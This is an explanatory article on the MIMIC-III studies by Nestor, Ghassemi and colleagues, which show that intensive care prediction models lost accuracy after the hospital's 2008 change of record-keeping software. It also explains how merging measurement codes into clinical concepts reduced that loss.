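# Clinical prediction models across years of care: the MIMIC studies by Nestor, Ghassemi and colleagues

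## Why does the year of care matter when a hospital prediction model is tested?

A clinical prediction model estimates a patient's chance of an outcome such as death in intensive care, sepsis, or a stay of more than three days. Developers build the model from the electronic health record (EHR), a hospital's database of patients' measurements, diagnoses and treatments. A learning algorithm finds patterns that link past patients' records to their outcomes. The hospital then applies the model to patients who arrive later, sometimes years later, so a realistic test trains the model on earlier patients and tests it on later ones.

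Most published tests have not taken the year of care into account. Researchers compare their models on public datasets, whose curators usually conceal when each patient was treated, to protect privacy. Without the years, researchers split the patients at random, so the training and test sets both contain old and new cases. In *Rethinking clinical prediction* (2018), Nestor, McDermott and colleagues obtained the missing years for one widely used intensive care dataset, trained models on its early patients and tested them on later ones. They repeated the experiment in *Feature Robustness in Non-stationary Health Records* (2019) with more kinds of model and more ways of preparing the data. Accuracy fell in both studies, most sharply around a 2008 change of record-keeping software.

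### MIMIC-III and its shifted dates

The dataset is MIMIC-III (Medical Information Mart for Intensive Care), which a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compiled from the 2001 to 2012 records of a single Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. Nestor and colleagues give its size as about 38,600 adults and 58,900 hospital admissions, but the admissions figure also includes newborns. Johnson, Pollard and colleagues (2016), in *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, count 38,597 adults with 49,785 admissions, plus 7,870 newborns. The MIMIC documentation gives a total of 58,976 admissions, including those of newborns.

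The MIMIC records are detailed, with an average of more than 4,500 bedside observations per admission, and they are easy to get. A researcher takes a course on protecting research participants, signs an agreement not to try to identify anyone, and waits a week or more for approval. Much of the research on machine learning in medicine has therefore used records from this one hospital.

Before releasing the MIMIC data, Johnson and colleagues had to remove eighteen kinds of identifying information listed in HIPAA, the American health privacy law, including dates. Deleting the dates would have left no way to tell whether a fever came before or after an antibiotic, so they shifted all of a patient's dates by one random offset, to somewhere between the years 2100 and 2200. This preserves the time between a patient's events, the hour, the day of the week and roughly the season, but not the order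 in which different patients came to the hospital, because each patient has a different offset. *Timing errors and temporal uncertainty in clinical databases*, a narrative review, notes that this also makes it hard to study how a crowded day affects the people waiting for care.

Four invented patients show what the shift does to a test.

| Patient | Real year of care | Year shown in the dataset | Place in a random split |
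|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2003 | 2187 | test |
| B | 2005 | 2121 | training |
| C | 2009 | 2164 | training |
| D | 2011 | 2108 | training |

Sorting these patients by the dates shown puts the 2011 patient first and the 2003 patient last. Most researchers shuffle the patients instead, train on perhaps 80% of them and test on the rest. If the shuffle splits them as in the last column, the model trains on the 2011 patient and then makes a prediction for the 2003 patient. A hospital in 2003 could not have used data from 2011, and Nestor and colleagues warned in 2018 that random date shifts let researchers train on later patients and test on earlier ones without meaning to.

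Year-agnostic evaluation tests a model on randomly chosen patients, so the training and test data come from the same years. One problem is that the model can learn from patients treated after those it is tested on. Another is that, in a dataset of many thousands, a random split puts patients from every year into the training set. A model tested on a patient from 2011 has already been trained on many others from 2011, whose records reflect that year's treatments, measurement habits and software. A hospital that installed the model at the end of 2010 would have had no 2011 patients to train it on, so the random split doesn't test the hard part of deployment, which is making predictions in a year the model hasn't seen.

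Random splits are useful for testing how well a model handles new patients from the period it was trained on, and for detecting whether it has merely memorised its training cases. For a long time, MIMIC-III users also had little choice but to use them. They could tell from the form of a record which software had produced it, and so whether it came from before or after the 2008 change, but they could not date it more precisely. Nestor and colleagues noted in 2019 that the two teams that defined standard tasks for comparing prediction models on MIMIC-III both reported results from splits that ignored the date.

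Researchers still tend to ignore the year of care when they test models, even though public data with usable dates are now available. *Evaluating Model Performance in Medical Datasets Over Time* (Zhou, Chen and Lipton, 2023) found that none of the 23 papers from a 2022 conference on machine learning and health took time into account in its evaluation. It also identified five public sources of medical data with usable dates. One is MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, and it places each patient within a three-year range.

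### Two ways for a prediction to be good

Researchers usually score these models by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who had the outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect ranking scores 1.

Suppose a model predicts the risk of death for five patients. The two who die had predicted risks of 80% and 30%, and the three who survive had predicted risks of 50%, 20% and 10%. Pairing each patient who died with each survivor gives six pairs, and a pair is correctly ordered if the patient who died had the higher predicted risk. The patient at 80% ranks above all three survivors, and the patient at 30% ranks above all but the one at 50%. Five of the six pairs are correctly ordered, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

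Halving every prediction leaves the order of the patients unchanged, and so the AUROC stays the same. But the predictions become badly misleading, because the average predicted risk falls from 38%, close to the 40% of patients who died, to 19%. AUROC does not measure calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and the rates at which outcomes occur. A good ranking is enough for a doctor choosing between two patients for one free bed, but a doctor who treats everyone above a 10% risk also needs good calibration.

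A model's calibration can worsen slowly and by a lot. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* gives the example of EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery, across about 317,000 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start of the period, its average predicted risk was 5.6% and 4.1% of patients died. By the end, surgery had become safer and 2.8% died, but the average predicted risk had risen to 7.6%.

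### What changes from one year to the next

Temporal dataset shift is the general name for a difference between the data a model learned from and the later data it is used on. Write x for everything the model receives about a patient and y for the outcome. A prediction model is then an estimate of p(y|x), the probability of the outcome given the inputs. Guo, Pfohl and colleagues (2021), in *Systematic Review of Approaches to Preserve Machine Learning Performance*, define shift as any difference between training and test data in the joint distribution of x and y, and researchers commonly distinguish three kinds:

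- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs, p(x), while p(y|x) stays the same. The hospital starts to admit older patients, but a 75-year-old with a given set of readings runs the same risk as before.
- Label shift, or prior probability shift, is a change in the outcome rate, p(y), while p(x|y) stays the same. A disease becomes rarer, but the people who have it look just as they used to.
- Concept shift is a change in the relation p(y|x) while p(x) stays the same. A new treatment arrives, and patients with readings that once meant a high risk of death now mostly live.

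A change in how common a condition is can ruin a model's calibration without lowering its AUROC. If 80% of patients with a certain infection have a fever, 10% of patients without it do, and 20% of all patients are infected, Bayes' rule gives a feverish patient a probability of infection of 0.16/(0.16 + 0.08), or 67%. If the infection rate then drops to 5% and the fever rates stay the same, the probability falls to 0.04/(0.04 + 0.095), or 30%. A model from the earlier period will still predict 67%. Its AUROC holds up because it still correctly ranks feverish patients above the others, but the risk it predicts for them is now more than twice the actual risk.

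Butler, Riley and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare*, argue that several parts of the joint distribution of healthcare data usually shift together, so the damage to a model is hard to diagnose and a remedy designed for one kind of shift may not be enough.

The speed and cause of a change matter at least as much as its mathematical type. Many changes in a hospital are gradual. The local population ages, doctors adopt the findings of a trial, or they prescribe a drug less often. If these are the only changes, a model's predictions get worse slowly, and someone who checks the model every year has a fair chance of noticing.

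The way staff record the same facts can change overnight. Before April 2020, COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own in the international coding system, and hospitals filed cases under pneumonia or acute respiratory distress. When the code appeared, the records of the same illness changed. Butler and colleagues describe an invented hospital where a sepsis model fails because the monitoring equipment differs from that at the hospital that built the model. The engineers first try a standard correction for covariate shift, giving more weight to the training patients who most resemble the new ones. This helps little because the two machines would give different numbers for the same patient. The engineers instead need to convert one machine's readings into the other's.

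Beth Israel Deaconess made a change like this in 2008, when its intensive care units switched record-keeping systems, from CareVue to MetaVision.

### What earlier studies had found

Two earlier studies had tested models on later patients, with rather different results. Jung and Shah (2015) predicted which wounds would be slow to heal, using records of more than 150,000 wounds treated at outpatient centres over four years. Models that combine the output of several simpler ones did best when training and test cases came from the same period. According to Zhou and colleagues' summary, this benefit disappeared when Jung and Shah split the data at a cutoff date. Nestor and colleagues attribute this to covariate shift. The finding weakens the best argument for random splits, that they compare algorithms on equal terms, because the algorithm that does best on a random split may have no advantage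 on next year's patients.

The other study was more reassuring, at least about ranking. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models to predict which patients would develop acute kidney injury during their hospital stay. They trained the models on admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003 and tested them on the following nine years. AUROC stayed at roughly 0.75 throughout, but calibration drifted, and every model came to overstate the risk. The overstatement grew with time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the machine learning models.

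Over the same years the rate of kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, and Davis and colleagues linked the growing overprediction closely to changes in that rate. We would expect roughly this from the fever example.

Rescaling a model's predictions is easy and can correct the average predicted risk, but it cannot repair the ranking of patients, because multiplying every risk by the same factor leaves them in the same order. Taken alone, the kidney study might suggest that an ageing model needs little more than occasional rescaling. Whether ranking would also hold up through a change of record-keeping software was a separate question, which nobody had tested on MIMIC-III using the real years of care.

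### The two papers and the missing years

The 2018 paper, a short preprint, is by Bret Nestor, Matthew McDermott, Geeticka Chauhan, Tristan Naumann, Michael Hughes, Anna Goldenberg and Marzyeh Ghassemi. Nestor and colleagues presented the longer paper at the Machine Learning for Healthcare Conference in August 2019. Its author list adds Willie Boag and Gabriela Berner but does not include Chauhan, and Nestor and McDermott are its joint first authors. Ghassemi, the last author on both papers, is a computer scientist who works on machine learning for health and was then at the University of Toronto and Toronto's Vector Institute.

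The standard MIMIC-III agreement does not give access to real dates. For both papers, the team obtained a Limited Data Use Agreement, which gave them restricted access to the year of care. They could then, for example, train a model on patients from 2001 to 2005 and test it on patients from 2006.

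## How much accuracy did the models lose in later years, and why?

Both papers start from the same patients. Nestor and colleagues took each patient's first stay in intensive care from MIMIC-III and kept it if the patient was over 15 and stayed for at least 36 hours, which left 21,877 stays. Using only first stays avoids the complications of repeated stays by the same patient.

The models used data from the first 24 hours of a stay to predict death in intensive care, which happened in 7.4% of stays (about 1,600), and stays of more than three days, which made up 47.1%. Because each stay lasted at least 36 hours, there were at least 12 hours between the last measurement a model used and the outcome. Without that gap, a model could score well by detecting the final signs of a death that staff could already foresee.

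### From bedside charts to model inputs

The 2019 paper used 181 laboratory results and vital signs, plus seven inputs that encode the patient's gender and race. In the raw representation, each of the 181 has its own ItemID, the code under which MIMIC stores one kind of measurement. Staff take measurements at irregular times, so Nestor and colleagues averaged the readings under each ItemID for each hour. More than 90% of the resulting values were missing, because most patients have only a few of the possible tests and don't have them every hour.

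To fill the gaps, the team made three inputs from each measurement for every hour:

- The most recent value, which they carried forward until a new one arrived.
- A 1 if staff took the measurement during that hour, and a 0 if they did not.
- The number of hours since staff last took it.

If a nurse records a heart rate of 92 in the third hour and nothing in the fourth or fifth, the inputs for the fifth hour are 92 (the last recorded value), 0 (no measurement that hour) and 2 (hours since the last measurement). The last two are useful because staff tend to measure more often when a patient worries them, so the timing of a test can be informative whatever its result. With three inputs each, 181 measurements produce 543 inputs per hour and 13,032 over the day.

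### Four models and three ways to train them

The 2018 paper used only random forests. The 2019 paper compared four models that were in common use at the time:

- Logistic regression multiplies each input by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.
- A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the training patients.
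- An LSTM (long short-term memory) network is a neural network that processes the hours in sequence and carries a memory from one hour to the next.
- A GRU-D (gated recurrent unit with decay) is a related network for patchy data. When a measurement is missing, the network moves its last value towards the average, at a rate learned in training.

In both papers, Nestor, Ghassemi and colleagues trained their models in three ways, each imitating something a hospital might do. They tested the models on data from later years, 2003 to 2012.

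| Training regime | Training data when the test year is 2006 | Hospital practice it imitates |
|---|---|---|
| 2001–2002 only | 2001–2002 | Install a model once and never update it |
| Prior year | 2005 | Retrain every year on last year's patients |
| Full history | 2001–2005 | Retrain every year on all patients so far |

Prior-year training uses only the most recent data, so it has fewer records than full-history training, which also includes older records that may be long out of date.

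### Losses on raw measurements

In 2018, Nestor and colleagues reported that AUROC fell by about 0.3 for mortality when they tested on data from ten years later, and by about 0.15 for length of stay. Only one of their training regimes leaves a ten-year gap between training and testing, so the mortality figure applies to a model that a hospital installs and never updates.

The main results of the 2019 paper come from full-history training. Nestor and colleagues subtracted each model's AUROC in its worst later year from its AUROC in 2003, the first test year.

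| Model, raw representation, full history | Largest AUROC drop, death in intensive care | Largest AUROC drop, stay over three days |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.29 | 0.10 |
| LSTM | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| GRU-D | 0.18 | 0.01 |
| Logistic regression | 0.13 | 0.11 |

The mortality losses reported in 2018 and 2019 are similar in size but measure different things. The 2018 figure of 0.3 is for a model ten years out of date. In the 2019 paper, a model retrained every year on all the available data still lost 0.29 in its worst year.

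A drop of 0.29 in AUROC would take a model from ranking 85% of patient pairs correctly to ranking 56% correctly, which is little better than guessing. A small drop does not always mean that a model predicts well. Logistic regression lost the least on mortality, but its AUROC averaged only 0.64 over the ten test years, the lowest of the four models, so it had less accuracy to lose.

Even if nothing in the hospital changed, the worst of nine later years would also show some drop by chance. A typical test year had roughly 140 deaths, so by a rough calculation the standard error of a single year's mortality AUROC is around 0.02. Chance could therefore produce a drop of several hundredths, but hardly one of 0.13, let alone 0.29. The timing is also evidence against chance, because the raw models deteriorated rapidly in 2008.

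### One heart rate, two codes

When Johnson and colleagues built MIMIC-III, they put most of the records from CareVue and its 2008 replacement, MetaVision, into shared tables but kept each system's codes. MIMIC's *D_ITEMS* table, which defines these codes (ItemIDs), lists heart rate as 211 for CareVue and 220045 for MetaVision. Every MetaVision code is above 220000, and the two sets do not overlap.

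CareVue let staff type in their own descriptions, so misspellings and synonyms created extra CareVue codes for the same quantity. White blood cell count has three codes in CareVue (861, 1127 and 1542) and one in MetaVision (220546).

A doctor reads a heart rate of 130 the same way whichever software stored it. In the raw representation, however, the two software systems' codes for heart rate are separate, unconnected columns. If one patient treated in 2007 and another treated in 2009 both had a heart rate of 130 in the current hour, the two values would be in different columns.

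| Input | Patient in 2007 | Patient in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 211: latest value | 130 | filler |
| 211: measured this hour? | 1 | 0 |
| 211: hours since last measured | 0 | filler |
| 220045: latest value | filler | 130 |
| 220045: measured this hour? | 0 | 1 |
| 220045: hours since last measured | filler | 0 |

The value used to fill a gap depends on the software that prepares the data. In *MIMIC-Extract*, Wang, McDermott and colleagues (2020) describe a published version of the extraction code behind the 2019 experiments. In their own tests, they replaced a value that staff had never measured with the average across the training patients, and set the time since the last measurement to a large number. With this method, a model trained on CareVue data would receive the same average heart rate for every patient in 2009.

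The real reading is still in column 220045, but the model has not learned to use it. In the CareVue training data, that column held the same filler for every patient, so it could not help distinguish those who died from those who survived. A decision tree could not split on it, and logistic regression had no basis for giving it any weight.

The same thing happens to the other vital signs. A model that relied entirely on CareVue columns would give all MetaVision patients the same risk, apart from any differences due to gender and race. AUROC counts a tied pair as half right, so a model that gives everyone the same risk scores 0.5.

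This is an extreme covariate shift. The inputs changed completely, but a patient with a given heart rate and blood pressure presumably had much the same risk the week after the switch as the week before. The standard correction, reweighting the training patients, would not help because no CareVue patient resembles a MetaVision patient in these columns.

### Retraining after the switch

Retraining can repair the damage once the training data contain enough records in the new codes. How soon that happens depends on the regime.

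| Test year | Codes in the test data | Prior-year training data | Full-history training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | CareVue | CareVue | 6 years of CareVue |
| 2008 | both | CareVue | 7 years of CareVue |
| 2009 | MetaVision | both | 7 years of CareVue, 1 mixed |
| 2010 | MetaVision | MetaVision | 7 years of CareVue, 1 mixed, 1 of MetaVision |
| 2012 | MetaVision | MetaVision | 7 years of CareVue, 1 mixed, 3 of MetaVision |

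With prior-year training, the mismatch is worst in 2008, when a model trained only on CareVue records is first tested on MetaVision patients. In 2009 the training data include some MetaVision records, and from 2010 the codes in the training and test data match completely. Nestor and colleagues found in 2018 that the accuracy of models trained this way dropped suddenly during the change of system, whereas models trained only on 2001–2002 could not recover. None of the three training regimes kept the raw models at their expected accuracy throughout the switch.

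In 2019, Nestor and colleagues found that most raw models did not recover quickly under full-history training, even though the training data included every available MetaVision record. They called this result "perhaps unexpected". The more complex neural networks were also affected.

The likely reason, though neither paper tested it, is that most training patients still had CareVue records for several years after the switch. A learning algorithm selects inputs that work well across all its training patients, so it would favor the CareVue columns. Suppose a tree in a random forest splits first on the CareVue heart rate. Every MetaVision patient has the same filler value in that column, so they all go down the same branch, whatever their actual heart rate. The tree can still separate them further down using MetaVision columns, but it has few such patients to learn from and may run out of splits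 before it does.

Unlike the other models, GRU-D began to recover after about two years of new data. Nestor and colleagues suggest that its explicit handling of missing measurements may have helped.

After a change of codes, training on more years of records does not always improve a model. Seven years of records in the old codes can slow its adjustment to the new ones. But discarding them leaves little training data, because a single year supplied only about 2,000 stays.

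### Renamed data and slower drift

Most of the large loss in accuracy seems to come from renamed data rather than changes in the patients or their treatment. The timing of the loss fits this explanation. Merging the codes for the same measurement also cut the random forest's largest drop in accuracy at predicting mortality from 0.29 to 0.06. If new treatments had changed how vital signs relate to death, merging codes would not have restored the accuracy.

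A smaller experiment from 2018 supports the same conclusion. Nestor and colleagues trained random forests on 2001–2002 data using one raw feature at a time. The model that used only the Glasgow Coma Scale, a bedside score of how conscious a patient is, predicted mortality in later years with an AUROC above 0.77 for as long as that feature appeared in the records.

The hospital's data also changed for reasons unrelated to the switch. In 2004, four years before it, staff began to record mean arterial blood pressure under ItemID 6702 much more often. This may have changed the meaning of the input that marks whether staff took a reading, even though the code stayed the same and the column still held data. If nurses record this pressure only for patients who worry them, the presence of a reading is a warning sign. Once they record it for most patients, a model trained on the earlier data will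 wrongly count routine readings as warning signs.

Nestor and colleagues also point out that the typical values of a measurement can shift over time. On the length-of-stay task, they found that performance generally declined from year to year in the training regimes that used little data.

Each published drop is the difference between 2003 and the worst later year, so it combines any of this slower drift with the effect of the switch. The switch may also have changed more than the codes. Johnson and colleagues had to keep fluid intake data in separate tables because the two systems recorded it so differently. Renaming is the best explanation for most of the loss, but the raw results alone do not show its exact share.

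### How much random splits overstated accuracy

Nestor and colleagues also tested the 2019 models the usual way, on patients chosen at random regardless of year. The year-by-year scores below are averages over 2003 to 2012 with full-history training.

| Model, raw representation | Death: random split | Death: year by year | Long stay: random split | Long stay: year by year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
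| Random forest | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| GRU-D | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Logistic regression | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| LSTM | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

Every model scored higher on the random split. Shuffling puts thousands of MetaVision patients into the training data, so the test doesn't reproduce the sudden switch to MetaVision that a hospital would have faced in 2008.

The random forest's average gap, about 0.05 before rounding, is much smaller than the drop of 0.29 because the average combines good years with very bad ones. The model's mortality score had a standard deviation of 0.13 across years, compared with 0.02 across random splits. A hospital that relied on the 0.82 would have had no warning of how poorly the model would perform in 2008.

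Smaller training sets, rather than the passage of time, may explain part of the gap. The random splits trained each model on half of the stays, or about 10,900. The model for 2003 was trained only on the 2001–2002 patients, who numbered about 2,200, as the 2018 paper implies. This difference could have lowered the scores in the early test years, and with them the ten-year average. The papers did not test the effect of training-set size separately, so this is an inference.

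Small training sets cannot explain the fall in 2008, however. The full-history training set grew about tenfold between the first test year and the last, so the models had more data than ever when their accuracy fell. If patients were spread evenly over the years, the set would have reached 10,900 patients at around the time of the switch. With merged codes, the random forest's gap shrank to 0.017 on training sets of the same sizes. This suggests that size played a minor role, although sparse raw columns may need more patients than merged ones.

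## Why did grouping measurements into clinical concepts help, and where does it fall short?

Clinical aggregation gives a model one column for heart rate, whichever software recorded it. For the 2019 paper, Nestor and colleagues used expert knowledge to sort the 181 ItemIDs by hand into 68 clinical categories. They converted the readings in each category to a common unit and averaged them. They then filled in missing values and added the two inputs that show when staff last took a measurement.

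### From 181 codes to 68 concepts

These invented white blood cell counts, in thousands of cells per microlitre, show what merging does. All are from the same hour of a patient's stay.

| Column | Patient in 2007 | Patient in 2009 |
|---|---|---|
| 861 (CareVue) | 12 | empty |
| 1127 (CareVue) | empty | empty |
| 1542 (CareVue) | 14 | empty |
| 220546 (MetaVision) | empty | 13 |
| Merged white blood cell count | 13 | 13 |

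In the raw representation, these two patients share no filled column. After merging, they have the same value in the same column, so whatever a model learned from the 2007 patient also applies to the 2009 patient. The input that marks whether staff took a measurement also becomes 1 for both.

Merging cut the share of missing hourly values from over 90.6% to 78.25%, mostly by reducing the number of columns from 181 to 68. The model still gets nearly as many values per patient in an average hour, about 15 (21.75% of 68 columns) compared with up to 17 before merging (at most 9.4% of 181).

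Fewer columns also make learning easier. Merging cuts the inputs for one patient's first day from 13,032 to 4,896, and the whole dataset has only about 1,600 deaths to learn from. This probably explains why merging raised accuracy even on random splits, where the training data include plenty of patients from both systems. On those splits, logistic regression's mortality AUROC rose from 0.71 to 0.85 and the LSTM's from 0.70 to 0.84, so part of the benefit is unrelated to the passage of time.

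### Accuracy with merged codes

The yearly results below come from models retrained each year on all earlier patients. As before, "largest drop" means the fall from 2003 to the worst later year, and the figures in brackets are for the raw representation.

| Model, clinical aggregation | Largest AUROC drop, death | Average AUROC, death | Largest AUROC drop, long stay | Average AUROC, long stay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
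| Logistic regression | 0.01 (0.13) | 0.81 | none (0.11) | 0.69 |
| Random forest | 0.06 (0.29) | 0.85 | 0.03 (0.10) | 0.68 |
| GRU-D | 0.07 (0.18) | 0.79 | none (0.01) | 0.67 |
| LSTM | 0.13 (0.22) | 0.77 | 0.02 (0.07) | 0.65 |

"None" means that 2003 was the model's worst year. For mortality prediction, merging removed nearly all of logistic regression's loss and about four-fifths of the random forest's, but only two-fifths of the LSTM's. Drops of 0.06 or 0.07 may be partly chance because a single year contains few deaths, but the LSTM's drop of 0.13 is too large to attribute to chance.

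Models still needed retraining after the codes were merged. In the 2018 experiments, Nestor and colleagues found that random forests kept their expected accuracy through the switch between record systems only when they were trained with both merged codes and data from all the earlier years.

The 2019 paper stresses that merging also made random splits less misleading, because the gap between the random forest's random-split and year-by-year mortality scores shrank to 0.017. The paper's tables imply that the gap shrank less for logistic regression (from 0.07 to 0.04) and GRU-D (from 0.06 to 0.04). For the LSTM, it grew from 0.02 to 0.07. On the length-of-stay task, no model's gap changed by more than about 0.01.

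The LSTM improved, but its random-split score improved more than its score on future years. A shortage of training data could be one reason, since neural networks tend to need many examples and few were available for the early test years. But a shortage cannot explain the drop of 0.13, because that drop is measured from 2003, when the training set was smallest. A hospital that chose this LSTM for its random-split AUROC of 0.84 would still have seen worse performance on future patients.

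### Automatic alternatives

Sorting codes by hand is slow, so Nestor and colleagues also tried two automatic methods. One was principal component analysis (PCA), which replaces many inputs with a smaller number of weighted sums that keep as much of the variation among the training patients as possible. The team used it to reduce the 543 raw inputs per hour to 68, the same as the number of clinical categories.

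PCA did consistently worse than the raw representation on later years, probably because it has no information about what a column means. In training data from CareVue alone, the MetaVision columns never vary, so they get no weight in any of PCA's sums. For MetaVision patients, those sums then consist almost entirely of values filled in for missing measurements. UMAP, a more flexible compression method, had similar trouble, and small year-to-year changes in the data were enough to make a model obsolete.

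On random splits, PCA improved mortality prediction for two of the models, raising AUROC from 0.71 to 0.79 for logistic regression and from 0.70 to 0.75 for the LSTM. Anyone choosing between PCA and raw codes from these results would have picked PCA, which did worse on future patients.

The second method uses each ItemID's text label. Software searches the label for concepts from the Unified Medical Language System, a collection of medical vocabularies that gives every concept its own code. ItemIDs whose labels contain the same concept then share a feature. Jen Gong, Tristan Naumann, Peter Szolovits and John Guttag published the method in 2017, and Naumann's *Leveraging Text Representations for Clinical Predictive Tasks* (2018) describes it in full.

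For example, the software finds five concepts in the label "ankle brachial index left": "ankle brachial index" (a comparison of blood pressure at the ankle and in the arm), "left", "ankle", "brachial" and "index". Gong's team discarded any concept that lay inside a longer one, so they kept only "ankle brachial index" and "left".

They then trained logistic regression models on patients from one record-keeping system and tested them on patients from the other. The data covered 18,244 patients from CareVue and 12,701 from MetaVision. The inputs were a standard severity score and the number of times each kind of event appeared in the first day's record, but not the measured values. The two systems already shared some codes, such as those for laboratory tests and prescriptions. Switching to concepts raised the share of CareVue features that also occurred in MetaVision from 36% to 56%.

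Models built on shared concepts transferred between the two record systems better than models built on ItemIDs. This held in both directions, for predicting death in hospital and stays of more than 11.3 days, though the gain in AUROC for mortality was sometimes only about 0.01. Within a single system, using concepts instead of ItemIDs lowered AUROC by less than 0.01.

In the 2019 experiments, Nestor and colleagues found that this method helped GRU-D and logistic regression recover somewhat after the switch, but did not help the random forest or the LSTM. Naumann had already found that the software often has too little context to tell which concept a CareVue label refers to, because the labels are short and full of typing errors and inconsistent abbreviations.

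Another likely weakness is that a concept such as "left" can group different quantities. Gong's team only counted events, and a count of everything recorded on the left side of the body still means something. Nestor and colleagues used measured values, and combining a pressure with a temperature because both labels contain "left" would produce a clinically meaningless number. Neither team tested this explanation.

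### How little data the tasks need

The success of merging also has to be judged against how difficult the tasks were. In 2018, Nestor and colleagues trained a random forest on merged data from 1,982 patients treated in 2001–2002, and it predicted mortality among patients from 2012 with an AUROC of 0.744. When they cut the training set to 220 patients, of whom perhaps 16 died, the AUROC was still 0.692. The coma score alone did better than both models, with an AUROC above 0.77.

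The 2019 results suggest the same. When models used merged codes and trained on all earlier years, their accuracy stayed roughly level from the first test year to the last, even though the training set grew tenfold. Nestor and colleagues concluded that additional data soon stop helping on both tasks. They urged researchers to take up harder tasks or look for useful signals outside the 181 measurements.

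Wang and colleagues agreed that the two tasks are relatively easy. They proposed the harder task of predicting, hour by hour, whether staff will start or stop a ventilator or drugs that raise blood pressure.

The case for saturation is weaker on another measure in the 2018 paper, the area under the precision–recall curve. This measure reflects how many of the patients a model flags go on to have the outcome, and random guessing scores about the same as the outcome rate, here around 0.07. Removing 1,762 patients from the training set, which left 220, lowered the score from 0.270 to 0.195. The larger training set would therefore be useful to a hospital worried about false alarms.

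### Detail lost in merging

Wang and colleagues published a larger version of the mapping in MIMIC-Extract, which sorts 269 raw features into 104 groups. Merging features discards the distinctions between them. For example, MetaVision has separate codes for finger stick (225664), serum (220621) and whole blood (226537) glucose tests, but Nestor and colleagues merged all three into one blood sugar feature.

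In Wang and colleagues' data, the mean glucose value was 150.2 for finger sticks, 136.2 for serum and 131.8 for whole blood. These differences don't prove that any of the tests is biased, because staff may use them on different patients or at different times. But if a hospital started to use finger sticks more often, its merged glucose values could rise without any change in its patients. Merging also removes from the model's input which test staff chose, which might have indicated how ill they thought the patient was.

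Readings can also differ between the two record-keeping systems. Average heart rate is almost identical, at 85.1 in CareVue and 84.8 in MetaVision. But peak inspiratory pressure, the highest pressure in a patient's airway as a ventilator delivers a breath, averages 25.3 in CareVue and 20.4 in MetaVision, a gap of about 0.8 standard deviations. Gentler ventilation or a difference in what the two systems recorded could explain this. Either way, a model trained on pre-2008 data from the merged column would have received noticeably lower values afterwards.

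Losing this detail evidently mattered less than the gain from merging measurements when predicting death or a long stay. It may matter more in a harder task, such as deciding when to change a ventilator setting. Nestor and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested only two tasks, and that performance on both levels off quickly.

### A mapping made with hindsight

Grouping measurements into clinical concepts should protect a model through a change of software only if someone adds the new codes to the mapping in time, though neither paper tested this. The experts who made the MIMIC mapping could see the codes of both systems, but a hospital that trained a model in 2007 would have had a mapping for CareVue alone. When it switched to MetaVision, heart rates would have arrived under code 220045, which that mapping did not contain, so the merged column would have been as empty as the raw one.

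Hospitals plan a change of record system well ahead, so staff could match the new codes to the old concepts before the new system goes live. They would not need to wait for new patients and their outcomes, whereas GRU-D needed about two years of new data before its performance on raw codes began to recover.

The amount of manual mapping is a bigger problem. MIMIC-III has roughly 9,000 items specific to CareVue and 3,000 specific to MetaVision, but Nestor and colleagues mapped 181 codes. Naumann notes that a modern record system may hold more than 100,000 distinct items, too many to remap by hand. Nestor and colleagues accepted that other hospitals' systems would need new groupings, made with help from clinical experts. Wang and colleagues put the MIMIC groupings in a file that users can edit, but warned that manual curation makes it hard to add new tests. MIMIC-IV comes from the same hospital,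 but Gupta, Gallamoza and colleagues wrote a separate program to extract and clean its data (*An Extensive Data Processing Pipeline for MIMIC-IV*, 2022).

The published mapping is careful, but it has no counterpart for MetaVision patients of the total coma score, which predicted death so well by itself. The group for that score contains a single code, 198, from CareVue. Wang and colleagues left out the separate scores for eye opening, movement and speech, which add up to the total.

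Sometimes a new variable has no exact equivalent among the old ones. Naumann describes a register of heart operations that once had two variables, one for any history of smoking and one for current smoking. Its managers replaced them with a single variable for current or recent smokers. A patient who quit twenty years ago had a history of smoking under the old scheme but doesn't count as a current or recent smoker under the new one. The old variables didn't record when former smokers quit, so regrouping them can't identify those who had smoked recently.

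### Changed practice under shared names

Merging codes can sometimes reduce the effect on a model of a change in how staff record measurements. For example, staff's use of code 6702 for mean arterial blood pressure jumped in 2004. The published mapping groups this code with seven others for the same quantity. Code 6702 has a value in about 0.3% of patient-hours and the whole group has one in 86%, so the jump would barely affect a model that uses the merged column.

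Grouping works less well when a change affects a whole group. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) studied such a change in MIMIC-IV, the hospital's move from the ninth to the tenth edition of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The number of diagnosis codes rose from about 13,000 to 68,000. To limit the effect, the team merged the diagnosis and procedure codes of both editions into common chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system.

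They used these chapters, together with facts such as age and gender, to predict death in hospital across 239,246 admissions. They trained two models that combine many decision trees, a random forest and a gradient boosting model, on each year from 2008 to 2019 and tested every model on every year. The models generally did best when the training and test years were both before or both after the change of edition. The data split into the same two periods, even after merging.

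After the change, several common chapters became rarer and others more frequent, while the death rate stayed stable. Fernández-Narro and colleagues suggest that the new edition moved some conditions and procedures from one chapter to another. They also found that the link between certain chapters and death had changed. Merging names does not correct this kind of change, which is called concept shift.

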